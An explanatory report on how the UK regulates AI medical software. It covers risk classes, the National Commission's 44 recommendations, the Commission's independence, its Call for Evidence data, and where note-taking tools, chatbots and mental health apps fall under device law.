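# The UK government's acceptance of all 44 recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare

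## How the UK regulates medical software today

On 6 October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body without statutory powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the Commission in September 2025. The agency announced the acceptance in *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) and on the same day opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme that tests regulatory ideas on real products. Acceptance is a policy commitment and changed no law, so companies that want to sell medical software in the UK still face the same rules as before.

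### What makes software a medical device

The main law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. *Life sciences A to Z*, by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, summarises its definition of a medical device, which includes any instrument, appliance, software or other article for use on humans to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. The definition also covers articles for injuries and disabilities, for investigating or replacing parts of the body, and for contraception. AI has no separate category, so software that learned from scans is judged in the same way as software that follows hand-written rules, by whether it has a medical purpose.

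The purpose that counts is the one the manufacturer states, called the intended purpose. Regulators look for it in the instructions for use, the labelling and the promotional material, according to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, by another law firm, Bristows. A disclaimer in small print will therefore do little for a product whose website promises to detect cancer. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, a joint advice service for developers and health providers, tells developers to describe the device's structure and function, the patients it is for, who will use it and where. It also warns them that the MHRA reads each of these broadly, as an objective observer would. In *Crafting an intended purpose*, the MHRA treats an inadequate definition as a potentially serious failure to meet the device requirements, for instance because users then lack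 the information they need to use the software safely.

Two ambient voice products, which listen to a consultation and write it up, can use much the same technology but be regulated differently because their makers claim different things for them. The MHRA's guidance on *Ambient voice technology enabled products* places some of these products under device law and leaves others out. Products meant only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review fall outside it, according to the health technology news site HTN in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. But TORTUS, a voice product built on a large language model, was on the market as a medical device of the lowest risk class when it took part in a workshop that the MHRA describes in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*.

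### Risk classes and who checks them

Once a product qualifies as a medical device, the manufacturer applies the classification rules to the product's intended purpose. General medical devices fall into four classes: Class I for low risk, IIa and IIb for medium risk, and III for high risk. (Tests on samples such as blood, which the law calls in vitro diagnostics, have their own categories.) The class determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs over the device's life and whether anyone outside the company must review it.

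Most Class I medical devices don't need an outside assessment before they are sold. The manufacturer declares that the device meets the regulations, registers it with the MHRA and may then sell it, a process known as Class I self-declaration. Class I devices that are sterile or have a measuring function do need an outside assessment, as the MHRA explains in its guide *Regulating medical devices in the UK*. Many AI products reach the market by self-declaration, and the Commission thinks some of them warrant more scrutiny.

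If a device is above Class I, the manufacturer must have it assessed by an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates and monitors. According to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper to the Commission's call for evidence, the approved body reviews the clinical evidence, risk management, manufacturing and quality systems, labelling and instructions for use. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The MHRA itself decides whether a new drug gets a licence, but for a new device it normally supervises the organisations that do the assessment.

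### Two marks and two sets of rules

A device can carry the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark if it has passed its assessment or its maker has properly self-declared its conformity. The mark indicates that the device meets the 2002 Regulations. It is valid in England, Wales and Scotland, but not in Northern Ireland or the EU.

The other mark, the EU's CE mark, matters more in practice. Over 90% of the medical devices registered for use in the UK carry one, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). Great Britain accepts these devices without a second assessment. Currently, that acceptance ends on 30 June 2028 for most general devices approved under the EU's older directives, or earlier if their certificates expire, and on 30 June 2030 for those approved under its current regulation. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced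 a plan to drop the time limit for devices that comply with current EU rules. The plan still needs legislation and parliamentary approval, according to EconoTimes's *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). In *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, the trade journalist Ross Law (2026) wrote that the plan effectively shelves the post-Brexit idea of requiring such devices to have a separate UK mark by 2030.

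If most devices arrive with an EU approval, the Commission's proposals on assessment before sale would affect only the minority that come by the domestic route, unless ministers also attach conditions to CE-marked AI products. The 90% figure covers medical devices of every kind, and the share among AI products may differ. After sale, the MHRA's enforcement and market surveillance powers apply to CE-marked devices on the British market too.

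Northern Ireland and Great Britain have different device rules because of when the EU changed its own. The 2002 Regulations originally put three EU directives, from 1990, 1993 and 1998, into UK law. The EU then replaced those directives with two regulations. The one for general devices began to apply on 26 May 2021, after the UK's post-Brexit transition period had ended, so Great Britain never adopted it and kept rules based on the directives. Northern Ireland has access to both the UK's internal market and the EU's single market, and in return follows the EU's device rules. A device sold there needs a CE mark, and also needs a UKNI mark if a UK-based body assessed it. Some products can therefore be sold in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland.

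The domestic rules are also changing for reasons that have little to do with the Commission. The MHRA consulted until 19 June 2026 on draft regulations for devices entering the British market, according to the recruitment firm Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026). September's amendments to the government's Health Bill are a move towards a licensing regime for devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

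### The bodies involved

Of the six main public bodies involved with AI in British healthcare, only the MHRA, an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), regulates devices. DHSC sets health policy, leads the reform of device law with the MHRA and pays for most of the agency's device work. NHS England has run the health service in England, but in March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the body and move its work into DHSC, which requires legislation. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments and technologies work well enough, and cost little enough, for the NHS to use. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects hospitals, GP practices and other care providers in England. The Health Research Authority oversees the approval of health research. It welcomed the government's response on the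 day of publication in *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA, NICE, the CQC and the Health Research Authority jointly provide the advice service for developers.

### A stroke tool, from stated purpose to first scan

Suppose a company in Leeds has trained a model to flag suspected strokes on CT scans of the head. Because strokes need fast treatment, the software would read each scan as soon as it is taken and alert a doctor to any that suggest a stroke.

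The company first writes a sentence or two stating the software's intended purpose. The software analyses head CT scans of adults with stroke symptoms and alerts hospital stroke teams to scans that may show a stroke. It is intended for hospital radiologists and stroke doctors. This purpose excludes children and GP practices, and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. The AI and Digital Regulations Service advises developers to ask at this stage whether they can produce clinical evidence for each element of the purpose, and to treat the purpose as probably unsuitable if they cannot. If all the company's scans came from two hospitals with the same make of scanner, it has to collect more scans or narrow the intended purpose.

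Finding signs of disease to help diagnose it is a medical purpose, so the tool is a medical device. We assume that the classification rules put it in Class IIa. The class matters because if the company could argue for Class I by describing the tool more narrowly, for example as software that only reorders the radiologist's queue, the tool might reach hospitals on the company's own declaration that it meets the requirements.

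In Class IIa the Leeds company has to build a technical file. The regulations require manufacturers to show that a device is safe enough for its intended patients under normal conditions of use. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Baroness Merron (2025) replied as a health minister to recommendations from the Regulatory Horizons Council, a government advisory committee. She said this general duty already covers the two best-known weaknesses of medical AI, bias and poor generalisation, meaning that a model does worse on patients unlike those it was trained on. The company would therefore test its model on scans it had kept out of training, count missed strokes and false alarms, and break the results down by age, sex and type of scanner.

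An approved body reviews the file and the company's quality system. If both are in order, it issues a UKCA certificate, and the company can put the mark on its product. If the company also wants to sell in Northern Ireland or the EU, it would do better to get a CE mark through an EU notified body, the equivalent of an approved body, because Great Britain accepts that mark too. With either mark, the company then registers the tool with the MHRA. A company based abroad must first appoint a UK responsible person, who handles registration and answers to the MHRA on its behalf. The MHRA's public database lists the product's risk class and manufacturer. It may not give the product's intended purpose, and Merron said in 2025 that the government had no plans to make manufacturers publish it.

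Once a hospital buys the tool, it and the company should agree on how they will share patient data and complete a data protection impact assessment before any data flows. Someone also has to connect the software to the scanner and decide who is notified when it raises an alert. Device law covers this stage much less than the earlier ones. The Regulatory Horizons Council had recommended that manufacturers work with each hospital on evidence that an AI device would probably perform safely there, and that their contract cover monitoring and a fallback if the device had to be withdrawn. Merron accepted both points only "in principle". On the first, she pointed to future guidance on staged deployment and on-site checks. On the second, the MHRA's view was that procurement should handle it. A careful hospital will run the tool silently alongside its radiologists for a few weeks before relying on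 it, but the certificate does not require this.

When a patient comes in with a drooping face and a weak arm, the software processes the scan and alerts a stroke doctor, who looks at the images and decides what to do. Once the software is in use, the company must run a surveillance system, under regulations that took effect in June 2025, and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

If the company had wanted to try its tool on patients earlier, to gather evidence for the file, it might have needed approval for a research study. The line between research and ordinary use is not always clear with this kind of software. The Health Research Authority says in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it asked the Commission for more clarity on this.

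### A single assessment for a product that changes

The approved body in this story examined one version of the tool, using evidence from particular hospitals. That is sensible for a hip implant, because the thousandth patient receives the same design that was assessed. But the stroke tool will be different within a year, because the company will collect more scans, retrain the model and want to release the better version, and then perhaps another. Henrietta Hughes (2025), England's patient safety commissioner and the Commission's deputy chair, argued in *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe* that device rules mostly predate AI and suit stable products with defined uses. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that AI would upset four assumptions behind his agency's approach to regulation, the first being that development takes a long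 time.

The Commission's final report adds a second difficulty, which is that AI products may "perform differently in different settings" because they depend on the data, staff and working habits around them. Merron had already accepted a version of this in her letter. She wrote that local differences affect other devices too, but the evidence indicated that AI devices may be more sensitive to a hospital's infrastructure and mix of patients. The stroke tool might do well in Leeds but, with the same code, miss more strokes in a coastal town with older patients and an older scanner.

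Under current law, manufacturers must monitor their devices once they are on sale, investigate serious incidents and correct faults. The objection is that independent scrutiny comes mostly before a device goes on sale, and what happens afterwards depends heavily on the manufacturer noticing that something has gone wrong. This is a particular problem for the stroke tool, because a missed stroke may look like human error, and no one may think to report the software.

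ABHI (2026), the trade association for British health technology companies, disputes that all AI needs special treatment. It told the MHRA that a locked algorithm, one that does not change itself in use, carries risks comparable to those of ordinary software, and that existing surveillance may control them adequately. It would reserve extra monitoring for algorithms that update themselves. This reasonably answers the concern about products that change on their own, but it is a weaker answer for the coastal hospital, where the algorithm is locked but the patients and the scanner differ.

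## What the Commission was asked, what it heard and what it recommended

ABHI had a seat on one of the Commission's working groups and also answered its public Call for Evidence. When the final report came out on 10 September 2026, one of the association's directors welcomed it in the MHRA's press release. Several companies and professional bodies were just as involved.

### The remit and the people

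The MHRA announced the Commission on 26 September 2025 under a title that describes its remit fairly well, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. Commissioners would advise the agency on rewriting its rules for AI in healthcare, with publication due in 2026. The government had already committed to making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and ministers also hoped that clear rules would bring new products to British patients first and attract investment. The Commission was not asked whether the NHS should use more AI. It also had an urgent second task, to help settle the position of note-taking assistants for doctors, because regulatory uncertainty was holding them back.

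Alastair Denniston chaired the Commission. He is a consultant ophthalmologist in Birmingham and a professor of regulatory science, and he runs CERSI-AI, a national centre for research on regulating medical AI. His deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the patient safety commissioner. The MHRA named ten other members at the launch. They included Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a health policy think tank; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Richard Susskind, a lawyer known for his work on technology and the professions. Raymond Chua, who runs Singapore's health regulator, joined in November 2025, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) for that month.

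At the launch the MHRA also promised experts from Google and Microsoft. Their people sat on the Technology Working Group, one of four groups that advised the core Commission, and neither company has an employee among the commissioners. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists 31 organisations in the technology group, including Anthropic, Apple, Google DeepMind, IBM and Palantir. Its members also include smaller firms that sell medical AI, such as Brainomix, which makes software for reading stroke scans, as well as the investor General Catalyst and the law firm Bristows. No patient organisation is listed for this group.

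The Health Systems Working Group, which Hughes chaired, also had 31 organisations. Hospitals, royal colleges and the doctors' and nurses' regulators made up much of it. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, represented patients. BSI and TÜV SÜD, which earn money by assessing devices, were also members. The other two groups represented government. One included 13 public bodies in London, among them NICE and the Cabinet Office, and the other represented Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

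Each month the working groups discussed a topic before the commissioners considered a paper on it, along with the groups' feedback. In February 2026 the topic was the role of developers, and the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) of the commissioners' meeting show that the paper already incorporated comments from all four groups. Companies therefore had a chance to shape a paper about their own duties. Hospitals and regulators could comment too, and it would be hard to write workable rules for this technology without asking the people who build it. But the published minutes are brief and attribute almost nothing to particular organisations, so an outsider can't trace which company asked for what.

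### How independent it was

The MHRA headed its September press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). "Led by NHS doctors" is accurate as a description of who chaired the meetings. Denniston and Hughes both practise in the NHS, and at least three of the other commissioners are doctors. However, the MHRA set up the Commission and organised its work, which the headline doesn't make clear.

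The MHRA hosted the Commission, supplied its secretariat, ran its Call for Evidence and published its report. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, chaired the group of London public bodies. Paul Goldsmith, a non-executive director of the agency who chairs its regulatory and safety committee, attended from the first meeting, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) for October. He was not among the twelve members announced three weeks earlier. The MHRA (2026) writes in its summary of the Call for Evidence that Denniston and Hughes chaired the Commission "on behalf of the MHRA". Cathie Sudlow, a commissioner who led the group for the devolved nations, called the Commission "MHRA-led" on the day of its launch.

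This arrangement created a conflict of interest, because the Commission later recommended stronger enforcement powers for the agency that hosted it. Advisers with no ties to the MHRA might well have proposed the same thing. The commissioners also criticised their host, recognising at the February meeting that the current system was "already under significant strain" and that small changes were unlikely to be enough.

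At the launch, Tallon said that the MHRA would act on the Commission's advice. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) for January 2026 record that he told the commissioners ministers would give the support needed to carry out their recommendations, which appeared more than seven months later. These assurances make the government's acceptance of all 44 less surprising. The acceptance may reflect only goodwill, but commissioners who worked so closely with officials may also have avoided proposals that ministers would have turned down.

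The final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), lists members' declared interests in an annex. Some connections are clear from job titles alone. Lawrence is chief scientist at the company Trent AI. Dixon's Health Foundation was the Commission's research partner, so it helped produce the evidence that she and her colleagues weighed. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an American body, said when he joined that he would bring "the voice of the private sector".

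The outside praise in the September press release needs to be read with care for the same reason. ABHI, Philips, Newton's Tree and the Royal College of Radiologists all welcomed the report, and all four had seats on the working groups. ABHI disclosed its seat in its statement and the College said it had contributed, but Philips and Newton's Tree mentioned no such role in theirs. Newton's Tree's business is monitoring AI products in NHS hospitals, and its chief executive called the proposal for continuous monitoring "exactly right". He may be correct, since he sees these products fail first-hand, but his company has a commercial interest in the proposal.

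The Commission was more like an expert group hosted by the regulator, with chairs from outside it. Calling it "independent" is fair if that means most commissioners worked elsewhere and could criticise the existing rules, but the word would mislead anyone who pictured a public inquiry with its own staff and legal powers.

### What the 761 responses can show

The MHRA opened the Call for Evidence on 18 or 19 December 2025 (its summary gives "Thursday 19 December", but the 19th was a Friday) and closed it about six weeks later, on 2 February 2026. Anyone in the UK or abroad could respond, according to the MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions*. The eight policy questions were all optional. Four were multiple choice, and four asked for written answers of up to 500 words.

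The agency received 761 responses, of which 511 came from individuals, 238 from organisations and 12 from respondents who did not say which they were. Most of the individuals were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals. About 62% of those who described their organisation said it did not develop healthcare AI, while 16% had a product on the market.

HTN reported the three results that people quote most often. Of all respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient for safety and performance standards, 61% disagreed that its requirements for clinical evidence are sufficient, and 65% disagreed that it is sufficient for post-market surveillance, the monitoring of devices once they are in use. These totals fit the MHRA's own summary, which gives a range across groups of respondents for each question:

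| Current framework not sufficient for | All respondents | Lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58–81% |
| Requirements for clinical evidence | 61% | 57–65% |
| Post-market surveillance | 65% | 61–68% |

The 65% figure comes from a question about whether the present framework is sufficient, though it is sometimes summarised as a demand for more surveillance. A hospital that finds reporting duplicated and confusing could answer no and want reporting to be reduced and better organised.

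A larger problem is that respondents chose themselves. People who are worried about AI, or who sell it, have more reason to respond than people who have no strong view. The MHRA also asked commissioners in December to promote the exercise through their own networks, according to its *Summary minutes* (2025) for that month. Microsoft, Medtronic, Philips, Newton's Tree and the note-taking company Heidi all answered the Call for Evidence while they were also represented on the Technology Working Group. So 73% of respondents can't be taken to represent 73% of the public, doctors or companies.

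The totals also depend on how many people from each group replied. On data governance and privacy, 82% of patients and the public thought the framework insufficient, against 37% of industry respondents. At those rates, if only these two groups had replied, the total would have been about 60% with equal numbers from each, 71% with three patient or public respondents for every industry respondent, and 48% with the reverse ratio.

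The differences between groups show which disputes the Commission had to settle. When asked how the present framework affects innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards "loose" (52% to 37%), but healthcare providers, the organisations that buy the products, leaned towards "restrictive" (48% to 38%). This fits a common industry complaint about repeated checks. The trade body techUK, for example, wanted the NHS to assess a product once and reuse the result.

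The evidence is stronger where groups with opposed interests agree. At least 57% of industry respondents said the requirements for clinical evidence are insufficient, although companies would have to pay for any extra studies. The multiple-choice answers can't show whether they wanted tougher requirements or clearer ones. More than half of every group also wanted at least significant reform. Patients and the public were the only group in which at least as many people chose "complete overhaul" (35%) as "significant reform" (34%).

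A self-selected sample is good for finding problems, since one well-placed respondent is enough to reveal one. Some healthcare professionals, for instance, did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report suspected harm to the MHRA, covers medical devices, and an opinion poll would not have asked about this. The MHRA's summary of the written answers also mentions respondents who doubted that AI is appropriate in certain settings and others who raised its environmental impact. Denniston and Hughes nevertheless write in the final report's foreword that they heard no debate about whether healthcare should use AI, only about how. That may well be true of most people they met.

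It is hard to say how much the Call for Evidence influenced the recommendations. By 28 January, five days before it closed, the commissioners had agreed that moving some of the burden of proof to the period after sale, with stronger continuous oversight, could balance safety and innovation better. They heard early findings from the Call on 23 February. The core idea of the final report therefore came from working papers, expert discussion and earlier research, and the responses later supported it. The commissioners could still have dropped the idea if the responses had opposed it.

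The Call was also a small part of the engagement. The MHRA says the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The Call's 761 respondents would be about 6% of them. Most of the others presumably took part in surveys, including a nationally representative poll that is better evidence of public opinion than the Call. In the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026), Hughes also describes roundtables with over 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and representatives from across the health system.

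### Three chapters and 44 recommendations

The Commission concluded that regulation must become more "proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", as the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) puts it. Proportionate regulation gives riskier products more scrutiny and safer ones less. Lifecycle-based regulation continues that scrutiny after sale, through every new version of the product. System-wide regulation also gives duties to hospitals, professionals and health departments, because a device that works well can still do harm in a badly prepared hospital.

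The report's three chapters follow this division fairly closely. One chapter covers the first two ideas, and another covers trust. The table below is based on HTN's account of the recommendations, except for the last column, which is inferred from who holds the relevant powers today.

| Chapter | What its recommendations cover | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate lifecycle regulation | Which software is a device and how risky it is; staged authorisation; approval of changes; performance reports and the Yellow Card scheme; penalties; regulatory sandboxes | The MHRA and manufacturers |
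| System-wide responsibility and safe management | Duties of manufacturers, providers and professionals; contracts; AI readiness; redress for patients | DHSC, the devolved health departments and healthcare providers |
| Trust, transparency and predictability | Openness about AI in a patient's care; safety information; public involvement; clear information for device users; early contact between companies and regulators | The MHRA, other regulators and healthcare providers |

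The recommendations in the first chapter would change the most for the Leeds stroke tool. The company might be able to start in a few well-prepared hospitals under supervision, agree in advance how it will update the model, and report regularly on the software's performance. In that chapter, the Commission also treats health equity as part of safety and performance, so a tool that missed more strokes in one ethnic group would have a safety problem even if its average accuracy was excellent.

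The second chapter covers what happens after a hospital buys the tool. The Commission wants contracts to set out the risk controls each side has promised, because it worries that frontline staff will otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Much of this lies outside the powers of the MHRA, the device regulator that the Commission advises, which helps to explain why the Commission addressed so many of its proposals to health departments and hospitals.

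The third chapter covers transparency and predictability, which the Commission grouped together as matters of trust. Transparency is mainly for patients and the staff who use a device, while predictability is mainly for companies, which want to know what regulators will require before they spend money. The two aims could conflict in practice, for example if a company wanted its early conversations with a regulator to stay private.

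The 44 recommendations are counted equally but vary a great deal in weight. Some would give the MHRA new powers over companies, including the power to fine those that break the law. Others would provide educational material on how regulation works or a place for hospitals to share good practice.

Respondents to the Call for Evidence wanted monitoring after sale and a clearer division of responsibility, and the chapters cover both substantially. Respondents disagreed about whether the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer should be liable for harm. The Commission proposed that DHSC bring organisations together to make sure patients have access to redress, which leaves the hardest part of the liability question for later. None of the three chapters focuses mainly on patient data, although 82% of patients and the public found the present framework insufficient in that area. Data protection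 has its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which may be a good reason for the gap, but this will not reassure the respondents who worried about private companies profiting from NHS records.

Most of the recommendations also assume that someone has the time and skill to carry them out. *Regulating AI in healthcare*, a commentary from the publisher BMJ Group, says it is unclear whether regulatory capacity and infrastructure can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to wide use. But Dixon, who helped write the recommendations, thinks the real test is whether the NHS itself has the capacity, skills and systems to put AI into use and monitor it safely.

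## Deciding which software counts as a medical device, and how risky it is

The Commission's first recommendation concerns two decisions that come before any others: whether a product is a medical device, which regulators call qualification, and which risk class it falls in. Most of the duties the Commission wants to place on manufacturers depend on the answers. If a product isn't a device, its maker has no duty under the 2002 Regulations to monitor it after sale, and tougher monitoring rules for devices wouldn't apply to it.

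### Why so much software is in Class I

Two rules from a 1993 EU directive largely determine the class of medical software in Great Britain. Both concern "active" devices, a category that includes software as well as powered equipment. Under Rule 10, an active device falls in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" of a patient's condition. Under Rule 12, any active device that no other rule covers falls in Class I.

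The MHRA reads "direct diagnosis" fairly broadly. Software qualifies if it diagnoses a condition by itself, if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, or if its maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. The Leeds stroke tool's alerts are probably decisive information, so Class IIa looks right for it.

Software that treats people can fall outside this test. An app that delivers a course of therapy for depression may diagnose nothing, so it can fall into Class I under Rule 12. In May 2026 experts complained to HSJ, a trade magazine for health service managers, that draft regulations would allow this. According to a summary of the story by Patient Safety Learning (2026), a company could certify its own chatbot for people with severe mental illness, in the same category as a walking stick. One reason is that the classification rules have historically focused on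 physical harm, as the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains. A therapy chatbot can instead cause harm by giving a bad answer to someone who is suicidal.

HTN reports that the Commission found companies self-declare many AI products as Class I, so little is known about the risks and benefits to patients. Problems are hard to see even after sale. ABHI told the MHRA that information systems cause harm indirectly, when their outputs mislead people or people trust them too much, and that enforcement for self-declared products has been "especially low-visibility". Its criticism of enforcement carries some weight because ABHI represents the industry.

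Buyers can also mistake registration for approval. Participants in the MHRA's February 2026 workshop worried that companies market Class I registration as a mark of quality, and they wanted a campaign to explain that it isn't one. The NHS may have encouraged the mistake. Suppliers of note-taking tools used to need Class I registration to join an NHS supplier registry, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. A hospital manager could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the listed suppliers' products.

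### What the Commission would change

The Commission wants to update the definition of a medical device to make it clearer when the law covers software and AI. It also wants to classify devices by clinical risk and over their whole lifecycle, partly to address the "known limitations" of Class I self-declaration. It aims to keep the burden on low-risk products proportionate.

Some products would presumably move up a class under such a system. The therapy chatbot is an obvious one, because its users are very ill and a wrong answer could be fatal. An app that reminds people to do their physiotherapy exercises could stay in its current class. The Commission says only that some self-declared products "may warrant oversight beyond self-registration" before hospitals use them. That leaves room for something between a company's own declaration and a full assessment by an approved body, such as a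 short evidence summary that the MHRA checks.

A better definition of medical device software will be harder to write than a better set of risk classes. According to the MHRA's *Chapter 10*, the government had already planned to define software in law as "a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data". That definition would cover a payroll system as well as a stroke tool, so regulators would still have to rely entirely on medical purpose to tell them apart.

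Purpose is a hard test to apply to products that give advice. Participants in the February workshop agreed that telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but thought it could become medical advice if the person is taking medication for obesity. They listed verbs that tend to signal a medical purpose, including "diagnose", "screen", "assess" and "prescribe", but accepted that no single word is decisive. They suggested flowcharts and more objective terms, which would help a company with an ordinary product but probably not one whose product gives the same advice to healthy people and to patients.

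### Where the line falls for note-taking tools

The MHRA's most detailed attempt to separate medical devices from other software is its guidance on ambient voice technology, published on 29 July 2026. NHS England drew attention to it the same day in a letter to the heads of NHS trusts and regional bodies, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The guidance explains how the MHRA interprets existing law, but creates no new legal duties. It works through nine imaginary products, four of which fall under medical device law. The table compares them by task.

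| Task | Outside device law | Inside device law |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a consultation | The tool reports what the doctor and patient said | The tool offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments |
| Drafting letters and reports | The tool adds existing facts from the patient's record | The tool analyses test results and suggests a diagnosis |
| Preparing the next step | The tool sorts information into lists and points out gaps for the doctor to check | The tool decides which tests the patient needs and orders them itself |
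| Marketing a summary | The company promises less paperwork | The company says the summary "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" |

Suggesting clinical codes, which hospitals use to record conditions and treatments, also doesn't make a tool a medical device if it only matches the codes to terms someone said aloud. If a doctor says "type 2 diabetes", the tool can offer the code for it. The MHRA's example doesn't cover a tool that infers the patient may have diabetes from talk of thirst and tiredness.

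The five products outside device law all add no clinical judgement of their own, and a clinician can review what they produce. A company can't avoid device law with a disclaimer. In the "insights" example, the maker warns users that the feature does not replace ordinary diagnosis, but the product is still a device because the company advertises the feature and built it to suggest diagnoses.

The software in the marketing example is identical to a summarising tool that the MHRA leaves unregulated, and only the sales claim differs. That claim might even put the product in Class IIa, which requires assessment by an approved body, because promising to support a clinician's diagnostic work is one way to meet the direct diagnosis test. The MHRA doesn't give a class for this example, but it does say that a tool belongs in Class IIa if it estimates the probability that a patient has a disease and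 clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when deciding on treatment.

The Royal College of Physicians objects to this dependence on marketing. It argues that a summarising tool already makes judgements, because it selects what is important enough to include, and that doctors may later base decisions on the summary. If a patient mentions a reaction to penicillin in passing and the tool leaves it out, the next doctor could prescribe the wrong antibiotic, even though the tool recommended nothing.

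The MHRA responds that a clinician reviews the draft. But participants in its own workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find that the tool is usually right and stop checking. If that happens often, clinician review, the main safeguard for unregulated tools, will weaken as the tools improve. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* also reports complaints from doctors and patient advocates that the guidance leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

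The weak point in the College's case is that registering every tool in Class I would not have tested any of them. Makers would have had useful duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents, but they would still have declared for themselves that the summaries were safe, which is the practice the Commission criticises. An independent check on accuracy would need a higher class or a new kind of assessment.

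The boundary between medical devices and other software was unsettled before July, as TORTUS illustrates. It was in Class I when it joined the workshop, and the workshop report describes a product that transcribes consultations, extracts the relevant information and turns it into notes and letters. That looks much like the products the MHRA now places outside device law, although the maker's claims could still make it a medical device.

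### Chatbots, mental health apps and shared models

The MHRA's reasoning is most awkward when applied to general-purpose chatbots, which far more people can access than a hospital's note-taking tool. If a company sells an assistant for writing, coding and other tasks, and makes no medical claims for it, the company has not obviously given it a medical purpose, even if users ask it about chest pain. The MHRA says of voice products that misuse and unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose. Applied to chatbots, the same reasoning would leave most general assistants outside medical device law.

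This defence is limited because the MHRA also expects makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. A company that advertised its assistant with a scene of a worried parent describing a child's rash would struggle to argue that it did not intend the assistant for medical use.

Workshop participants wanted to go further and judge a product by what it actually does. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. They were partly concerned about competition between safe and unsafe products. If the maker of a regulated health tool blocks questions it hasn't tested the tool on, frustrated patients may take those questions to a general chatbot that answers everything. A strict rule for devices alone could therefore push people towards products that no device regulator has seen. But stopping all medical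 advice would make chatbots less useful to people who only want to understand their own care, such as what a blood pressure reading means.

The participants' other test, the wording of the answer, is less convincing. They thought that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a device but that "You may have this disease" would not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. Under that test, a company could keep its product from counting as a device by adding "may" to every answer, though the word is unlikely to reassure a patient told they may have cancer. The test is also hard to reconcile with the MHRA's position on classification that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a member of the public.

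Mental health apps raise the same problem, in a field with no clear boundary between wellbeing and illness. One app may offer both a breathing exercise for a stressful day, which has no obvious medical purpose, and a programme to treat panic disorder, which does. The law firm Hill Dickinson reports in *MHRA* (2026) that the MHRA published guidance in January 2026 to help people choose and use these apps, and that it also covers the line between devices and wellness products. Such guidance helps careful users, but it can't make up for a missing assessment, and someone in a crisis is badly placed to check an app's regulatory status.

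Numan, a digital healthcare company, brought a similar case to the workshop. It offered its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain customers' blood test results. Participants thought that using personal medical data could make Nu a medical device, or bring it close to being one. They could not say whether telling a customer "you have low iron" is information and "you are anaemic" is a diagnosis. The customer would probably act in much the same way after hearing either.

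The same language model could be used in three products: one that writes up consultations for a GP, one that coaches people on their diet and one that suggests diagnoses from test results. Device law applies to each product according to its purpose, so the first might be unregulated and the third in Class IIa, while the model itself has no class. This is sensible up to a point, because a mistake in a diet plan and a missed cancer are different risks. But a company can quickly turn a note-taking tool into a diagnostic one with a software update, and the MHRA expects it to reconsider its legal position every time it changes the product. If the company gets this wrong, a hospital may not notice, because the product can look the same after the update.

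### How wide to draw the line

The industry fears that regulators will define medical devices too broadly. The trade body techUK warned the Commission about "over-classification" and asked the MHRA to make clear that low-risk uses of general AI don't become medical devices by accident. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* welcomed the clarity of the July guidance. Small firms have the most to lose from a broad definition, because a company with ten employees can register a Class I device fairly easily but must prepare for an outside assessment for a Class IIa device. Workshop participants said that new manufacturers already struggle with the current rules. If the rules delay a tool that saves each GP an hour of typing a day, they also deprive patients of that time.

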